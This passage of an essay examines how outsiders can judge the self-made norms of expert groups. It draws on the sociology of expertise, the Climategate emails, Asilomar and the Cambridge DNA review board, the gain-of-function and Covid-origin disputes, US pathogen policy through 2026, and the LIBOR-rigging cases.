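People with neither kind of expertise can still use what Collins and Evans call discrimination, which means judging a claim by what they know of the people behind it. Their example is cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can happen at around room temperature. Its co-founder Martin Fleischmann knew far more about it than nearly everyone who dismissed it. The public could still dismiss it because news reports had made clear that mainstream scientists had agreed to reject it. This works only once most specialists agree, so it offers little help with the danger of human extinction from AI, about which specialists disagree.

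Collins and Evans admit that they have almost nothing to say about which fields are genuine. Their only test is whether a skill is continuous with accepted science, which sheep farming passes because of its connection to radiation ecology and astrology fails. They also openly start from a preference for a society in which specialists judge specialist questions. Their theory doesn't settle whether forecasting the arrival of very powerful AI is a real specialism.

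Wynne (2008), in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?*, replied that Collins and Evans had misunderstood what people were arguing about. Officials tend to treat a new technology as a question of risk and call in experts on risk. The public may care more about who controls the technology, what it is for, or whether they want to depend on the people who run it. If officials assume that risk is the only issue, anyone who still objects after hearing the risk estimate appears ignorant. Collins and Evans would leave these wider concerns to politics. Wynne answers that somebody has usually settled them before the technical work begins, and officials then present the result as pure science.

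In *No Funeral Bells*, Jasanoff (2020) argues that governments should explain who produced the facts they rely on, which concerns those people were responding to, and what chance anyone had to debate the facts.

The Cumbrian case supports both sides. How long caesium stays available to plants in peat is a factual question whose answer a vote cannot change, while who should pay for the ban is a political one. But the farmers also asked the ministry for measurements taken on the fells before Chernobyl, and it sent them figures from elsewhere. If nobody had taken any on the fells, an earlier decision about what was worth measuring had limited what any expert could know in 1986. Wynne is right that experts and officials can make such choices without treating them as political, but it doesn't follow that everyone has expertise on caesium.

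Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2025) were still answering critics, although they noted that both sides want to protect expertise from the new US government.

### Well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, thinks people should aim to trust the trustworthy and not the untrustworthy. She considers this a better aim than rebuilding trust, which is what institutions usually say they want when they lose public confidence. Trust is valuable to the person who gives it only if the recipient deserves it. People can trust too much, like the investors who handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, or too little, like the parents who refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine.

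Outsiders cannot learn from opinion polls how to decide which experts to believe. In a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll, 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists. These are attitudes to whole professions, but a sensible person may still distrust a particular doctor who has given poor care. An institution's popularity doesn't show that it deserves trust, either. O'Neill compares inferring trustworthiness from popularity to an advertisement claiming that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong.

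Judging trustworthiness is hard, partly because dishonest people hide their dishonesty. O'Neill recommends asking whether the person making a particular claim or promise is honest, competent and reliable in that matter, and what their motives are. Someone who knows little about computers can still look at the brand and the guarantee. Similarly, an independent audit of an organisation's accounts or conduct can help people who could never do the checking themselves.

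Many such checks fail because outsiders cannot use the results. Long reports are hard to read, and simple scores can mislead, as when a school league table counts a good mark the same in every subject. O'Neill observes that institutions spent 20 or 30 years adding targets, audits and reporting rules while trust generally fell in polls. She does not show that these measures caused the decline, and some of the lost trust may have been undeserved. Still, her observation is a fair warning to an AI company that expects a long technical report on its model to reassure the public.

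### What surveys of trust can tell

Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people and found that in most countries most people trust scientists. The average trust score was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Fears of a general collapse of trust in science therefore seem exaggerated. Respondents also wanted scientists to be active in society and policymaking, according to Social Science Space's *Survey Says … Most People Trust Scientists* (2025), written by members of the research team.

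Of the respondents, 78% thought scientists were qualified to do important research, 57% thought most of them were honest, and only 42% thought they paid attention to other people's views. The Cumbrian farmers had also complained that scientists didn't pay attention to others' views. Cologna and colleagues caution that distrust among even a small minority may affect how far policymakers use scientific evidence. Surveys may also misrepresent people with mixed feelings. Wynne thought a quick questionnaire could easily have recorded the farmers as "don't knows", although they had a great deal to say.

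A general survey also cannot show what happens when outsiders suddenly see how particular scientists work. That happened to climate scientists in November 2009, when someone hacked into a server at the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit and published more than 1,000 emails. The unit helps compile a leading record of global temperatures. In a 1999 email, its director, Phil Jones, wrote of using a "trick" to "hide the decline". Critics took this as a confession that he had concealed a fall in world temperatures.

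Jones had been preparing a graph for the cover of a report. Temperatures estimated from certain tree rings appear to fall after about 1960, although thermometers show warming, so he used thermometer readings for the later years. Researchers already knew about the problem with the tree rings, and "trick" was their slang for a neat method. Other emails are harder to excuse, because in them the scientists discussed ways to avoid releasing data to critics, and Jones asked a colleague to delete messages about a United Nations climate report.

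Several inquiries reported in 2010. The most detailed, led by the former civil servant Muir Russell, did not doubt the scientists' rigour and honesty, but found that they had repeatedly failed to be open and that the graph was misleading because it did not explain the switch to thermometers. The temperature record itself was sound. Russell's team downloaded public temperature data, wrote its own program and got similar results within two days. A second panel, under the geologist Lord Oxburgh, found no deliberate malpractice but was surprised that the unit had not worked more closely with statisticians. Britain's information regulator said that the university had not handled a request for information as the law required, though it was too late to prosecute anyone.

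American opinion shifted before any of these inquiries had reported. *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz et al., 2013) compared two national surveys of US adults. The share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% of 2,164 respondents in autumn 2008 to 57% of 1,001 around New Year 2010. The paper concluded that the Climategate emails had reduced both belief in global warming and trust in scientists, but it also pointed to the recession, unusual weather and a drop in news coverage. Trust fell mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. Americans as a whole still trusted scientists more than any other source on the subject.

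People who already disliked the conclusions of climate science were the most ready to lose trust in climate scientists. A group that hopes to survive a leak cannot control its critics' politics, but it can avoid real breaches of norms that they could point to.

### Three questions for an insider norm

These studies suggest three questions that an outsider can ask about any norm of a technical group without mastering the group's field: who gains from the norm, who checks it, and who agreed to bear its risks? None of the works above sets out the three questions together. A worrying answer is only a reason to look more closely at the norm.

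Asking who gains reveals the motives that O'Neill wants people to consider. The gain may be money, status, or freedom from criticism. The climate scientists who withheld data avoided arguments with people they thought hostile. Knowing the motive helps an outsider see where an independent check would be most useful, though a motive does not make a claim false, as Gieryn's Edinburgh anatomists showed.

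A check is most useful when the person doing it could find a fault and report it publicly without suffering for it. In Cumbria, the farmers found the fault in the bentonite experiment, but the scientists were free to ignore them. Russell's team, by contrast, could rebuild the temperature record from public data without the unit's help. When an AI safety funder gives grants to friends, an outsider can likewise ask whether anyone from outside the circle has read the rejected applications, and whether that person could publish what they found.

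Insiders most easily overlook the question about risk, because they may have accepted the risk themselves and forgotten that others bear it too. Jasanoff, in *Technologies of Humility*, similarly urges policymakers to consider vulnerability and distribution when they assess the unknown. Considering the people who bear a risk sometimes supports the riskier practice. Many people with AIDS wanted to try unproven drugs, and objected to rules that protected them from a danger they had chosen to accept. The Cumbrian farmers, however, had not chosen their risk. They lived beside a nuclear site whose managers had kept the extent of a fire secret, and then lost money by following the advice of scientists whose own livelihoods were not at stake.

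## What happened when biologists' safety norms came under outside scrutiny?

Biologists who work with dangerous organisms have mostly written their own safety rules, and since the 1970s outsiders have repeatedly asked whether those rules protect anyone else. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a group of residents examined the rules, the dispute ended within a year. Another dispute, about experiments that can make viruses more dangerous, began in 2011 and continues. Over that time, much of the power to decide has moved from biologists' own committees to the White House.

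### Asilomar, 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. This recombinant DNA could lead to new medicines, but nobody knew whether the altered bacteria could escape and make people ill. In 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers around the world to put off the riskiest experiments until they had discussed the danger. Researchers complied, although no law required it.

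The biologists met on 24–27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, 150 scientists from many countries attended, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists. Laboratory technicians and people who lived near laboratories had no representatives. The five organisers, all biologists, also drafted the conclusions, as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues note in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*.

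The organisers excluded discussion of whether someone could use the technique to make biological weapons and whether people should alter human genes. David Baltimore, one of the five organisers, told participants at the start that they were there to discuss safety. The narrow agenda made sense because they had only four days to reach agreement, but it also limited the meeting to the question on which biologists had the strongest claim to be the experts.

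Most participants agreed that the research should resume under strict rules. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, recommended matching the precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed rooms and filtered air, and others were biological, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The scientists thought a few experiments were too dangerous to do with the precautions then available.

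A committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these recommendations into guidelines, which it issued in July 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1 for the safest work to P4 for the most dangerous. NIH enforced them as a condition of its grants, so companies spending their own money did not have to follow them.

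Some scientists who did have to follow the rules broke them. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?* lists three cases. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene using a piece of carrier DNA that NIH had not yet certified. Researchers at Harvard did experiments without the safety agreement that NIH required. A Californian doctor gave recombinant DNA to patients in Israel and Italy who had thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease. None of these breaches caused an outbreak.

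Admirers of Asilomar see it as a model of responsible self-regulation because scientists noticed a possible danger before any accident, stopped work even though this set their careers back somewhat, and wrote rules that the government adopted. Nobody has since traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA, and NIH began relaxing its guidelines in the late 1970s. The example still appeals to AI researchers, and in 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar to agree on principles for AI.

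Critics see the meeting as a way of keeping the public out. *Dealing With Experts*, by the left-wing scientists and activists of Science for the People, pointed out that the biologists had asked scientists to discuss safeguards among themselves. After pesticides, industrial chemicals and nuclear power, people were already wary of assurances about safety. The critics gained more support for their view in 1977 and 1978, when Congress considered several bills to regulate the research. Many biologists lobbied against the bills, and none passed.

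The safety record doesn't show which of these readings is right. It is evidence that either the rules were strict enough or the danger had been small all along. But the critics objected to who had made the rules, and they could have objected to that even if the rules were excellent.

### The Cambridge review board, 1976–77

When Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, people there got a chance to make their own decision. A local weekly newspaper ran an exposé in 1976. Harvard's biologists were divided. The Nobel laureate George Wald and his wife Ruth Hubbard, also a biologist, led the opposition, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, an old foe of the university, sided with them. "Something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein," he said, according to Time's *Doomsday*.

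The city council held its first hearing on 23 June 1976, and residents packed City Hall. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* recounts that high school students opened the hearing by singing "This Land Is Your Land" and that one official came dressed as the American flag. Professors and deans from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) testified. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the council voted 5–4 at a second hearing on 7 July for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. It later extended the moratorium by another three months.

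Harvard and MIT complied with the moratorium, which covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment under the NIH guidelines. The council therefore relied on the scientists' own ranking of the dangers, even as it questioned their right to decide what to do about them.

The scientists' cooperation did not reassure everyone. Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write local rules for private laboratories, told Cambridge Day that their decision to pause was "noble" but that people took it as an admission of guilt. They reasoned that scientists would not accept limits on their work if it was safe. Neer says it had never occurred to the scientists that anyone would suspect them of doing something dangerous.

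The council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Cambridge Day reports that seven residents served on it and met twice a week for four months, although Time reported eight members. The chairman, Daniel Hayes, ran a heating-oil business, and the others included a nurse, a doctor, a structural engineer and a philosopher. None of them did recombinant DNA research. They questioned scientists on both sides, visited laboratories and staged a mock trial in which the opposing experts argued their cases.

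In January 1977 the board recommended letting the research go ahead in P3 laboratories, under the NIH guidelines and some extra conditions. Its report also said that scientists should not decide among themselves which risks the public had to accept. The council overrode Vellucci in February and passed an ordinance that Time called only slightly stricter than NIH's rules. The ordinance required that technicians be represented on the committees overseeing the work and that everyone doing the work have safety training, according to the National Library of Medicine. It applied to all such research in the city, whoever paid for it.

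Harvard and MIT lost about seven months on their P3 work and then got nearly the rules they had wanted. Opponents of the research could accept the process too. Wald said the board had done "a very important and highly successful job educating itself", The Harvard Crimson reported, and the biochemist Matthew Meselson, who disagreed with Wald about the research, was also impressed. The city set up a permanent biohazards committee. That December, three members of the old board advised the committee to review the research broadly (Dahl, 1977, *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*). Many biotechnology companies later settled in Cambridge, where the local rules also applied to them.

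The board had several advantages. It had months to learn the subject, heard from experts who disagreed, and could have recommended a ban. Residents also knew which building they were worried about. The board was also lucky, since its decision would look much worse today if recombinant bacteria had turned out to be dangerous. A city council would find it harder to handle a virus that could spread from any laboratory in the world, or a published method that anyone could copy.

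### Bird flu papers and laboratory accidents, 2011–17

Biologists normally publish their methods in full so that others can check and repeat the work. In 2011 two teams prepared to do so with studies of the bird flu virus H5N1, one led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin. H5N1 has killed about half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spreads from person to person. Both teams had made viruses that could spread between mammals, to learn whether a pandemic strain might arise naturally. NIH had funded the work as ordinary research.

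Fouchier described his results at a scientific conference that September, and journalists were soon asking why anyone would make such a virus. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals Science and Nature leave out the methods. It had never asked a journal to do this before. The following month 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments, which they eventually extended to a year.

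The board's plan was impractical because public health officials in countries with bird flu might need the full papers, and the US government had no workable way to share them with only some people. In February 2012 the World Health Organization called a small meeting, made up largely of flu specialists, which favoured full publication. The US board then considered revised versions of the papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and 12–6 to publish Fouchier's, and both appeared within months. In a letter that soon leaked, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted no, complained that officials had arranged the board's meeting to produce that result.

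Neither team broke a rule by doing the experiments, and nobody is known to have misused the papers. The episode mainly showed that no one was responsible for asking, before the work began, whether it was worth the risk. By the time outsiders could object, the viruses existed and several people knew how to make them. In 2012 the US government introduced a policy on "dual use research of concern", research that someone could easily misuse, and in 2014 it gave universities a formal role in reviewing such research.

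Supporters of the flu research had also argued that it was safe because the best laboratories did it. That became harder to believe in the summer of 2014, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, announced that it might have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax. Another CDC laboratory had accidentally contaminated a mild flu sample with H5N1 and sent it to the Department of Agriculture. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the NIH campus. Nobody fell ill, and none of the accidents involved a virus that scientists had made more dangerous. But if the CDC could mishandle anthrax, people had reason to doubt that any laboratory could always contain an enhanced flu virus.

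In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses. Such experiments are often called gain-of-function research, although the term also covers a lot of harmless biology. The pause lasted until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) began sending the riskiest proposals to a special review panel.

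In early 2019 Science reported that HHS had approved new work by both Fouchier and Kawaoka without announcing it. HHS would not say who sat on the review panel. Two supporters of tighter rules, Marc Lipsitch and Tom Inglesby, complained in the Washington Post that the government was keeping its reasons secret. The panel may have made good decisions, but outsiders could not tell, so an approval meant to show that someone had checked the work looked like another thing scientists were hiding.

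### Covid-19 and research in Wuhan

The Covid-19 pandemic began in Wuhan, a Chinese city with a leading laboratory for research on bat coronaviruses. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus came from an infected animal or from a laboratory accident. Knowing the origin would not settle whether the laboratory's safety norms were sound, because accidents happen even in careful laboratories, and a laboratory could have been careless without causing the pandemic.

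Laboratories now use four biosafety levels (BSL), which resemble the old P levels. At BSL-2, scientists do risky steps inside ventilated cabinets, but the room need not be sealed. BSL-3 adds controlled airflow and stricter protective equipment. Shi Zhengli, who led the coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, told Science in July 2020 that her group worked at BSL-2 or BSL-3. Biosafety manuals mostly let institutions assess for themselves which level to use for newly discovered bat viruses, many of which had never been known to infect a person.

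Some American virologists found this alarming. Ralph Baric of the University of North Carolina had worked with Shi and used BSL-3 for similar viruses. In a 2018 comment on a draft of a joint grant proposal, he wrote that scientists in China might grow the viruses at BSL-2, and that US researchers would "likely freak out". The Pentagon research agency DARPA rejected the proposal. The comment became public only in 2023, through a records request. Ian Lipkin, a virologist at Columbia University, said in 2021 that nobody should be studying bat viruses at BSL-2.

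So some specialists treated BSL-2 as normal practice, while others in the same field considered it plainly too lax. Like the exceptions Vaughan found at NASA, the practice could have continued for years without any visible reason to reconsider it. The criticism is serious even if the pandemic began in a market, because laboratories choose a containment level before they know what a virus can do.

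Lipkin also wrote "The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2" with four other scientists. Nature Medicine published it in March 2020. They argued that nobody had engineered the virus, and wrote that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible". Anthony Fauci, then the government's best-known infectious disease expert, cited the paper at a White House briefing.

In 2023 a U.S. House subcommittee released private messages among the authors. In early February 2020 the lead author, Kristian Andersen, had called a laboratory escape "so friggin' likely" because researchers in Wuhan were already doing this kind of work. Another author, Andrew Rambaut, worried about the uproar if anyone serious accused China of even an accidental release. Andersen told the subcommittee that new evidence, including a related virus found in pangolins, had changed his mind.

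In April, a month after the paper told the public that a laboratory scenario was implausible, Andersen was still telling his co-authors that he was not fully convinced laboratory work had played no part. Scientists often think aloud in private and then change their minds, as they should, and if the messages had stopped in February, they would be little more than embarrassing. Like the climate emails, they include harmless shop talk but also show a real gap between what experts said in private and what they published. They do not prove that the virus came from a laboratory, and no journal requires authors to print their earlier doubts, but readers who relied on the paper had good reason to want to know about those doubts.

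The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) accused EcoHealth Alliance of breaking formal rules. EcoHealth, a New York nonprofit that studied how diseases pass from animals to people, had given part of an NIH grant to the Wuhan Institute of Virology. HHS suspended EcoHealth's funding in May 2024, and in January 2025 it barred the nonprofit and its former president, Peter Daszak, from federal funding for five years. HHS said that EcoHealth had filed a progress report almost two years late, had not promptly reported an experiment whose results exceeded a limit in the grant, and had failed to obtain laboratory records from Wuhan. EcoHealth disputed these findings.

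HHS did not find that EcoHealth had caused the pandemic. NIH had said in 2021 that the viruses studied under the grant were too different from the pandemic virus to have been its source. NIH shared the blame for the poor oversight, since the HHS inspector general found in 2023 that it had not monitored the grant effectively. IBTimes UK's *Ecohealth Alliance Faces Criminal DOJ Probe After Funding Risky Wuhan Lab Research* (2026) reports that EcoHealth has also faced a criminal investigation by the Justice Department, and describes allegations of obstructing federal inquiries.

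In August 2026 David Morens, a former senior adviser to Fauci, pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the United States. Prosecutors said he had used a private email account to get around public records laws and had concealed or destroyed discussions of Covid-19 research grants, according to ABC News' *Ex-Fauci adviser pleads guilty to plotting to conceal COVID-19 research records* (2026). Some of the discussions were about reviving a controversial coronavirus grant. Morens had earlier denied to Congress that he was trying to evade the law. Prosecutors have not charged Fauci in the case.

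Prosecutors did not need to show where the virus came from to convict Morens, because public officials must keep their records whether or not the records are damaging. Morens hid messages about a disputed grant, so people who suspected a cover-up could point to a real one.

### US policy since May 2025

By then the Biden administration had written a stricter policy on dangerous pathogens, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. On 5 May, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to replace the policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also targeted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". In June NIH said it would end support for such research in countries of concern or with inadequate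 oversight, and suspend support for the rest, according to the University of Maine.

The White House missed its own deadline. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed drafts of the policy as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that the delay had no practical reason. Meanwhile, 40 projects that officials had flagged stayed on hold. About half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The suspensions also covered some antibody research.

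The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which the administration released on 28 July 2026, bans federal funding for work that is meant or likely to make a biological agent dangerous in any of seven ways. These include making it more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat, and reviving an extinct agent. The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural life. Earlier policies concentrated on listed pathogens or those that might cause a pandemic, but this one can apply to any agent.

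An experiment falls under the ban only if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences", and officials and scientists may disagree about which experiments meet that condition. Even Lipsitch said the policy could prove too lax or too strict, according to the Huxiu article. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said the policy was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, and one of its officers said the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

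The penalties make Gronvall's worry plausible. Scientists must state in writing whether a proposed study is, or might become, dangerous gain-of-function research. If they fail to recognise and report it, they and their university can lose federal life sciences money for up to five years. A cautious scientist may avoid any study that might be classed as dangerous, including useful work that a reviewer would have approved.

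The policy does fix some weaknesses of the earlier system. One national body will review borderline projects before they receive money, instead of each agency judging the research it wants to fund. The body must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and publish a report every year. Every university that receives federal life sciences money must also set up a review group, which the policy encourages but does not require to include local residents. In *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the government's health preparedness agency, ASPR, says the policy will "restore public trust."

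The national body is independent of the scientists who apply, but less independent of the government. Funding agencies set it up, some of its members are officials, and the White House has the final say over how agencies carry out the policy. A change of administration could change its standards. The ban largely excludes privately funded research, and stopping that research would take new legislation. Purely computational work is mostly exempt too, although the White House science office will monitor the use of AI in biology.

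Agencies had until 17 November 2026 to explain to universities how the rules would work. A week later Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still listed no guidance from NIH, and the flagged projects remained paused. NIH had, however, issued rules on a related danger. From July 2027, researchers with federal grants must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy.

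NIH also revived a research network on emerging diseases in October but banned it from looking for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers said the ban conflicted with the network's purpose, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). Collecting unknown viruses risks infection, but so does being unprepared when one reaches people on its own.

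The guidelines that grew out of Asilomar may soon be replaced as well. In August NIH proposed a replacement after holding six regional listening sessions and taking comments from researchers and the public (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). The new rules would extend beyond recombinant and synthetic DNA to natural disease agents and toxins. Universities would have to report every incident in a BSL-3 or BSL-4 laboratory, including possible exposures (NIH summary, 2026), and list their biosafety committee members online. Public comments closed on 19 October, and in late November NIH was still considering the draft.

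## What happened when bankers' norms came under outside scrutiny?

Bankers, like biologists, ran an important system under rules their own profession had written. The system produced the London Inter-bank Offered Rate (LIBOR), a benchmark interest rate used in other contracts. A company might borrow at two percentage points above LIBOR, for example, so its payments rose and fell with the benchmark. By 2012 contracts worth well over $300 trillion used LIBOR, according to the UK Supreme Court's *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025). Traders who stood to gain from a higher or lower rate often asked colleagues to help move it, and many asked openly. Regulators called this misconduct and fined the banks heavily, but many of the criminal cases against individual traders eventually failed.

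### How banks set LIBOR

The British Bankers' Association, a trade body, chose a panel of banks for each currency. Every business day, each bank estimated the rate at which it could borrow from other banks just before 11 a.m. London time, for loans lasting from one night to a year. The dollar panel had 16 banks, and for each length of loan the data company Thomson Reuters ranked their estimates, dropped the four highest and four lowest, and averaged the other eight.

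Bankers measure small changes in interest rates in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If one bank raises its estimate by 4 basis points and stays among the middle eight, the average rises by 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5 basis points. On $10 billion over three months, that is worth $10 billion × 0.00005 × ¼ = $125,000.

Traders could have such large sums at stake through interest rate swaps. In a simple swap, one side pays a fixed interest rate and the other pays LIBOR, both calculated on a notional sum that never changes hands. A bank that receives LIBOR gains when the rate rises, and the other side loses the same amount.

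Dropping the extreme estimates didn't stop a bank from moving the average, because even a dropped estimate affected which others were counted. Suppose a bank in the middle group plans to submit 5.00%, and the four lowest estimates, which are dropped, go up to 4.98%. If the bank submits 4.90% instead, it falls into the bottom four and pushes the 4.98% into the average, which drops by 0.25 basis points. Traders at Barclays understood this, and two told colleagues they hoped the bank's estimate would be "kicked out".

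The estimates were also hard to check. A bank usually hadn't asked for a loan of exactly the right kind just before 11 a.m., so its submitter, the employee who made the estimate, had to judge from other loans, the prices of related investments and what brokers were saying. During the financial crisis of 2007–09, banks often lent each other so little that several estimates could seem equally reasonable.

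### Why the requests seemed ordinary

The Financial Services Authority's *Final Notice* (2012) explains why the British regulator fined Barclays. At least 14 of the bank's traders had made at least 257 requests to its submitters between January 2005 and June 2009. Of these, 173 concerned dollar LIBOR, and the rest concerned yen LIBOR or EURIBOR, a similar benchmark for the euro. In February 2006 the dollar traders made requests on 16 of the 20 days when Barclays submitted an estimate. At least one trader would shout across the desk to make sure that no colleague wanted the opposite before sending a request. Another set calendar reminders such as "Ask for High 6M Fix".

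The submitters often complied with traders' requests. One replied "Done…for you big boy", and another offered a higher rate than the trader had asked for. The regulator compared 111 of the dollar requests with what Barclays then submitted. The submissions matched the requests about 70% of the time and went against them 14% of the time. Some matches may be coincidences, since rates also move for other reasons. But one submitter admitted adjusting the figures by one or two basis points to comply, and several others had promised in writing to help.

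The banks did little to discourage the practice. Barclays had no specific controls on its LIBOR submissions until December 2009. In March 2006 a trader told a manager by email that the desk influenced the bank's submissions to suit its own trades, and the manager did nothing. At Deutsche Bank the main submitters also traded swaps and other derivatives whose value depended on LIBOR. Tom Hayes, who traded yen derivatives at UBS and then Citigroup, said that nobody had trained him in the LIBOR rules, that his employers encouraged him to make requests, and that he saw other banks make submissions that served their own interests.

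Still, some of these bankers seem to have known they were doing something wrong, unlike the NASA managers in Vaughan's account, who thought they were following the rules. On 13 March 2006 a Barclays submitter told a trader, "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting", meaning 4.90% instead of 4.91%. The trader promised to write the submitter's name in golden letters in a future book about the business, but the submitter preferred not to appear in any book.

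Barclays also lowered its estimates to protect its reputation. Early in the financial crisis, journalists noticed that its estimates were higher than other banks' and asked whether Barclays was having trouble borrowing. Senior managers worried about the publicity, and managers below them told the submitters to lower the estimates. Barclays believed that its rivals were already submitting unrealistically low estimates, a practice bankers called lowballing. Thomson Reuters published each bank's estimates every day, which let outsiders compare them but also gave banks that worried about their reputations a reason to misreport.

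### Fines and losses

The Financial Services Authority fined Barclays £59.5 million in June 2012. This was the regulator's largest fine up to then, even after a 30% discount for settling early, according to its *Barclays fined £59.5 million for significant failings*. domain-b's *Barclays fined $452 million for Libor, Euribor manipulations* (2012) reports that American penalties brought the total to $452 million. Other banks settled later, and Law Journal Newsletters (2022) puts fines and penalties across the industry at about $8.5 billion.

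The British regulator did not need to prove fraud, because its rules required banks to observe proper standards of market conduct. LIBOR's definition covered only the cost of borrowing, so Barclays broke those rules by taking its traders' positions into account at all. The regulator described the harm mainly as a risk, saying that Barclays could have gained at other people's expense and damaged confidence in the benchmark.

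In November 2005 Matthew Connolly, who supervised derivatives traders at Deutsche Bank in New York, told a submitter in London that he would prefer a higher one-month rate. His traders were due to receive LIBOR payments on about $15 billion. The submitter entered 4.295% instead of 4.29%. The other seven estimates in the middle group were all 4.29%, so the published rate was 4.29063%. On $15 billion for one month, the increase over 4.29% is worth only about $7,800.

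Such a sum was small for a large bank, but traders made these requests often, and every dollar they gained came from someone else. The losers could not easily tell that they had lost money, unlike FTX customers, who found they could not withdraw theirs. Other people with contracts tied to the same rate gained or lost by accident. For example, when banks submitted artificially low rates, households with variable-rate loans could pay less interest, and their lenders would receive less.

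The practice comes out badly because the traders and their banks gained from it, hardly anyone checked it, and the people on the other side of the trades had never agreed to bear the risk that the bank would adjust the rate in its own favour.

### The American reversal

US prosecutors charged Connolly and Gavin Black, a Deutsche Bank trader in London, with wire fraud and conspiracy. A jury convicted them in 2018. In *United States v. Connolly* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed the convictions and ordered the lower court to acquit both men.

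The outcome of the appeal depended on whether the estimates that Connolly and Black had influenced were false. The British Bankers' Association had asked each bank for the rate at which it "could" borrow. The judges reasoned that if Deutsche Bank could have requested, received and accepted a loan at the rate it submitted, its answer was true, whatever the motive behind it.

The prosecutors had argued that each bank had only one true rate on any day, but the evidence at the trial contradicted this. James King, Deutsche Bank's main submitter, testified that he adjusted his spreadsheet by hand even on days when no trader had made a request. The brokers he consulted sometimes suggested very different rates. The prosecutors had not shown that Deutsche Bank couldn't have borrowed at the rates it submitted, so they had not proved that it lied.

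The Barclays submitter who had adjusted figures by a basis point or two similarly told the British regulator that he would otherwise have submitted different figures, but thought Barclays could still have borrowed at the adjusted rates. His submissions broke the regulator's rules but were truthful under the American court's test.

The judges wrote that what Connolly and Black had done "may have violated any reasonable notion of fairness" (quoted in Davis Polk, 2022). With this decision, appeal courts had overturned every US trial conviction for rigging LIBOR. In 2017 the same court had reversed the convictions of two former Rabobank traders for a different reason. Prosecutors had relied on evidence tainted by testimony that British regulators had forced the traders to give.

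The banks did not get their money back. *Second Circuit Reverses LIBOR Convictions*, by the lawyers Savarese, Anders and colleagues, points out that the US Justice Department had used its theory of the crime to obtain billions of dollars in penalties before the courts could test it. A bank may settle because a trial could cost it far more than a fine. The American settlements are therefore good evidence of what prosecutors believed but weaker evidence that a crime took place.

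### The British reversal

Between 2013 and 2019 Britain's Serious Fraud Office prosecuted 20 people over LIBOR and EURIBOR. Juries convicted seven and acquitted 11, and two pleaded guilty. Hayes, the first to stand trial, received a 14-year prison sentence in 2015. An appeal court cut it to 11 years, and he served five and a half, according to the financial news service IFR. A separate jury acquitted all six brokers accused of conspiring with him. Carlo Palombo, a Barclays trader convicted in 2019 over EURIBOR, received a four-year sentence.

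Hayes admitted asking for rates that would help his trades. He argued that submitters often had several equally good answers, and that he only wanted them to choose the one that suited him. He denied asking anyone to submit a rate they did not believe.

The jury never properly considered this defence. The judge told them that if a submitter had taken any account of trading advantage, the estimate was not genuine as a matter of law, even if the submitter would otherwise have chosen the same figure. Since Hayes admitted making the requests, the jury had little left to decide except whether he had been dishonest.

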